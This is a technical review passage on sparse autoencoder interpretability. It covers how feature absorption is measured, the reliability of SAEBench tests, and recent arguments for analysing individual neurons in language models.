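Chanin and colleagues also designed a measure for absorption itself. They first used k-sparse probing to find all the main latents for a letter, so that ordinary splits like upper and lower case would not count. Next, they collected tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was inactive. For each one they estimated how much every latent affected the model's spelling. They counted a case of absorption if the most important latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's. The absorption rate is then

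$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{tokens the probe classified correctly}}$$

The rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in those with a lower L0, which may help explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where the main latent is weakly active or where several latents together replace it. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so removing a latent from the original word has little effect.

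Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced the removal experiments with a measurement of direction, which works at every layer. For each token that the probe classifies correctly, they calculate how much of the probe's direction the main latents supply, *M*, and how much other latents supply, *A*. If the main latents supply less than the model's activation contains, the score for the token is

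$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Otherwise it is zero. The autoencoder's score is the average over all these tokens.

This version includes partial absorption. In the second row of the toy model's table, the general latent supplies 0.22 of the general concept and the specific latent supplies roughly the other 0.78, so the score is 0.78. Sensitivity at a threshold of zero would count the same input as a hit. The absorption score can therefore be high for a latent that is always at least slightly active, so it does not measure the share of instances that a latent misses.

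The new score may also count things that aren't absorption. With the published settings, any number of latents can contribute to *A*, even if each points only slightly towards the probe's direction. Suppose the main latent has a similarity of 0.6 with the probe and 40 other latents have similarities of 0.01 by chance, all equally active. Then *A* is 0.4, *M* is 0.6, and a token on which the main latent falls only slightly short gets a score of 0.4, although no single latent has replaced the main one. The original measure avoids this by requiring one dominant latent with a proven effect.

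Karvonen and colleagues applied the score to seven autoencoder designs. As in the earlier study, absorption was lower at high L0. It increased with width in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. A Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs the activation several times, first with a small set of its latents and then with larger and larger sets. The first reconstruction can't use specific latents outside the smallest set, so training favors keeping the general latents in that set active. Matryoshka autoencoders also had the best F1 in *SynthSAEBench*, which doesn't depend on the absorption score, so their advantage is probably real.

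All of this evidence concerns first letters. Spelling is an unusual concept because almost every word implies one first letter, and each word is frequent enough to have its own latent. Absorption could be less common for a concept like "harmful request", which has fewer fixed subtypes, but it could also be more common, and we can't determine which from the first-letter test.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

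Chanin (2026), a co-author of the absorption study, examined six of the tests in SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He repeated each test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared three of the tests with the known answers in *SynthSAEBench*. He left out the absorption score because it is meant to diagnose one particular failure, not measure general quality, so its noise and validity remain unexamined. Researchers could examine its validity with *SynthSAEBench* by directly counting how often a general latent is inactive while one of its specific concepts is present, then checking whether the absorption score agrees.

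Two of the tests that failed are group tests. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as a person's profession and gender, and measures how far removing a few latents corrects it. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one concept and checks that only the probe for that concept loses accuracy. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoder worse. At the usual setting of 10 latents, 11 of 35 trained autoencoders scored higher on spurious correlation removal than a perfect one built from the true concepts. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests.

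The most reliable test was a version of k-sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets where SAEBench's original version uses 5.

| Test with one latent | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Smallest reliable difference between two autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SAEBench's original version | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |

The accuracy of sae-probes rose from 0.763 with one latent to 0.800 with five, so the extra latents usually carried a little more of the concept. Close variants of one design were hard to tell apart even with this test. Among four Matryoshka variants, each trained three times, only 7 of 34 measures differed between variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction quality.

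A good score on the best available benchmark, even if reliable, is weak evidence that latents respond to most instances of their concepts. Fitting a k-sparse probe sets a cutoff for each latent, which can exclude weak false alarms that would count against the latent at a threshold of zero. On single concepts in the synthetic data, the one-latent score had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the latents' directions matched the true ones, but only 0.31 with the latents' F1. With 16 latents, the correlation with F1 was −0.22.

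### Recent studies of neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field gave up on neurons too early. If they are right, some of the problems above might be avoidable, because training a language model doesn't penalize having many active neurons and the argument for absorption therefore doesn't apply directly to them. But the researchers' main figures concern whether a neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which is closer to precision than to sensitivity.

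In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how many of the weak activations one includes. The estimate describes what a neuron does when it is active, so a neuron that responded only to "Wednesday" would count as having one job even though it missed the other six days of the week.

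The essay also gives tentative evidence that neurons split much as latents do. In image networks of different sizes, Cammarata found that a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had neurons for specific cars. Each of these specialized neurons would have low sensitivity to cars in general, however well it detected its own kind.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once to a model's output in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John", so a test based on that description would look for the wrong instances.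 The 1 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the model predicts "John" without this neuron. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, which suggests that one neuron seldom encodes a whole fact.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) describes neurons as predictable, but a test of such predictions can reveal missed instances of a concept only if it includes instances that were not selected for their activations.

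Detection experiments give more direct evidence about sensitivity, because a detector that misses too much harmful text will score badly. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Finding out how much of this shortfall comes from misses would require measuring the neurons' sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately, and the first-letter test would be an easy place to start.
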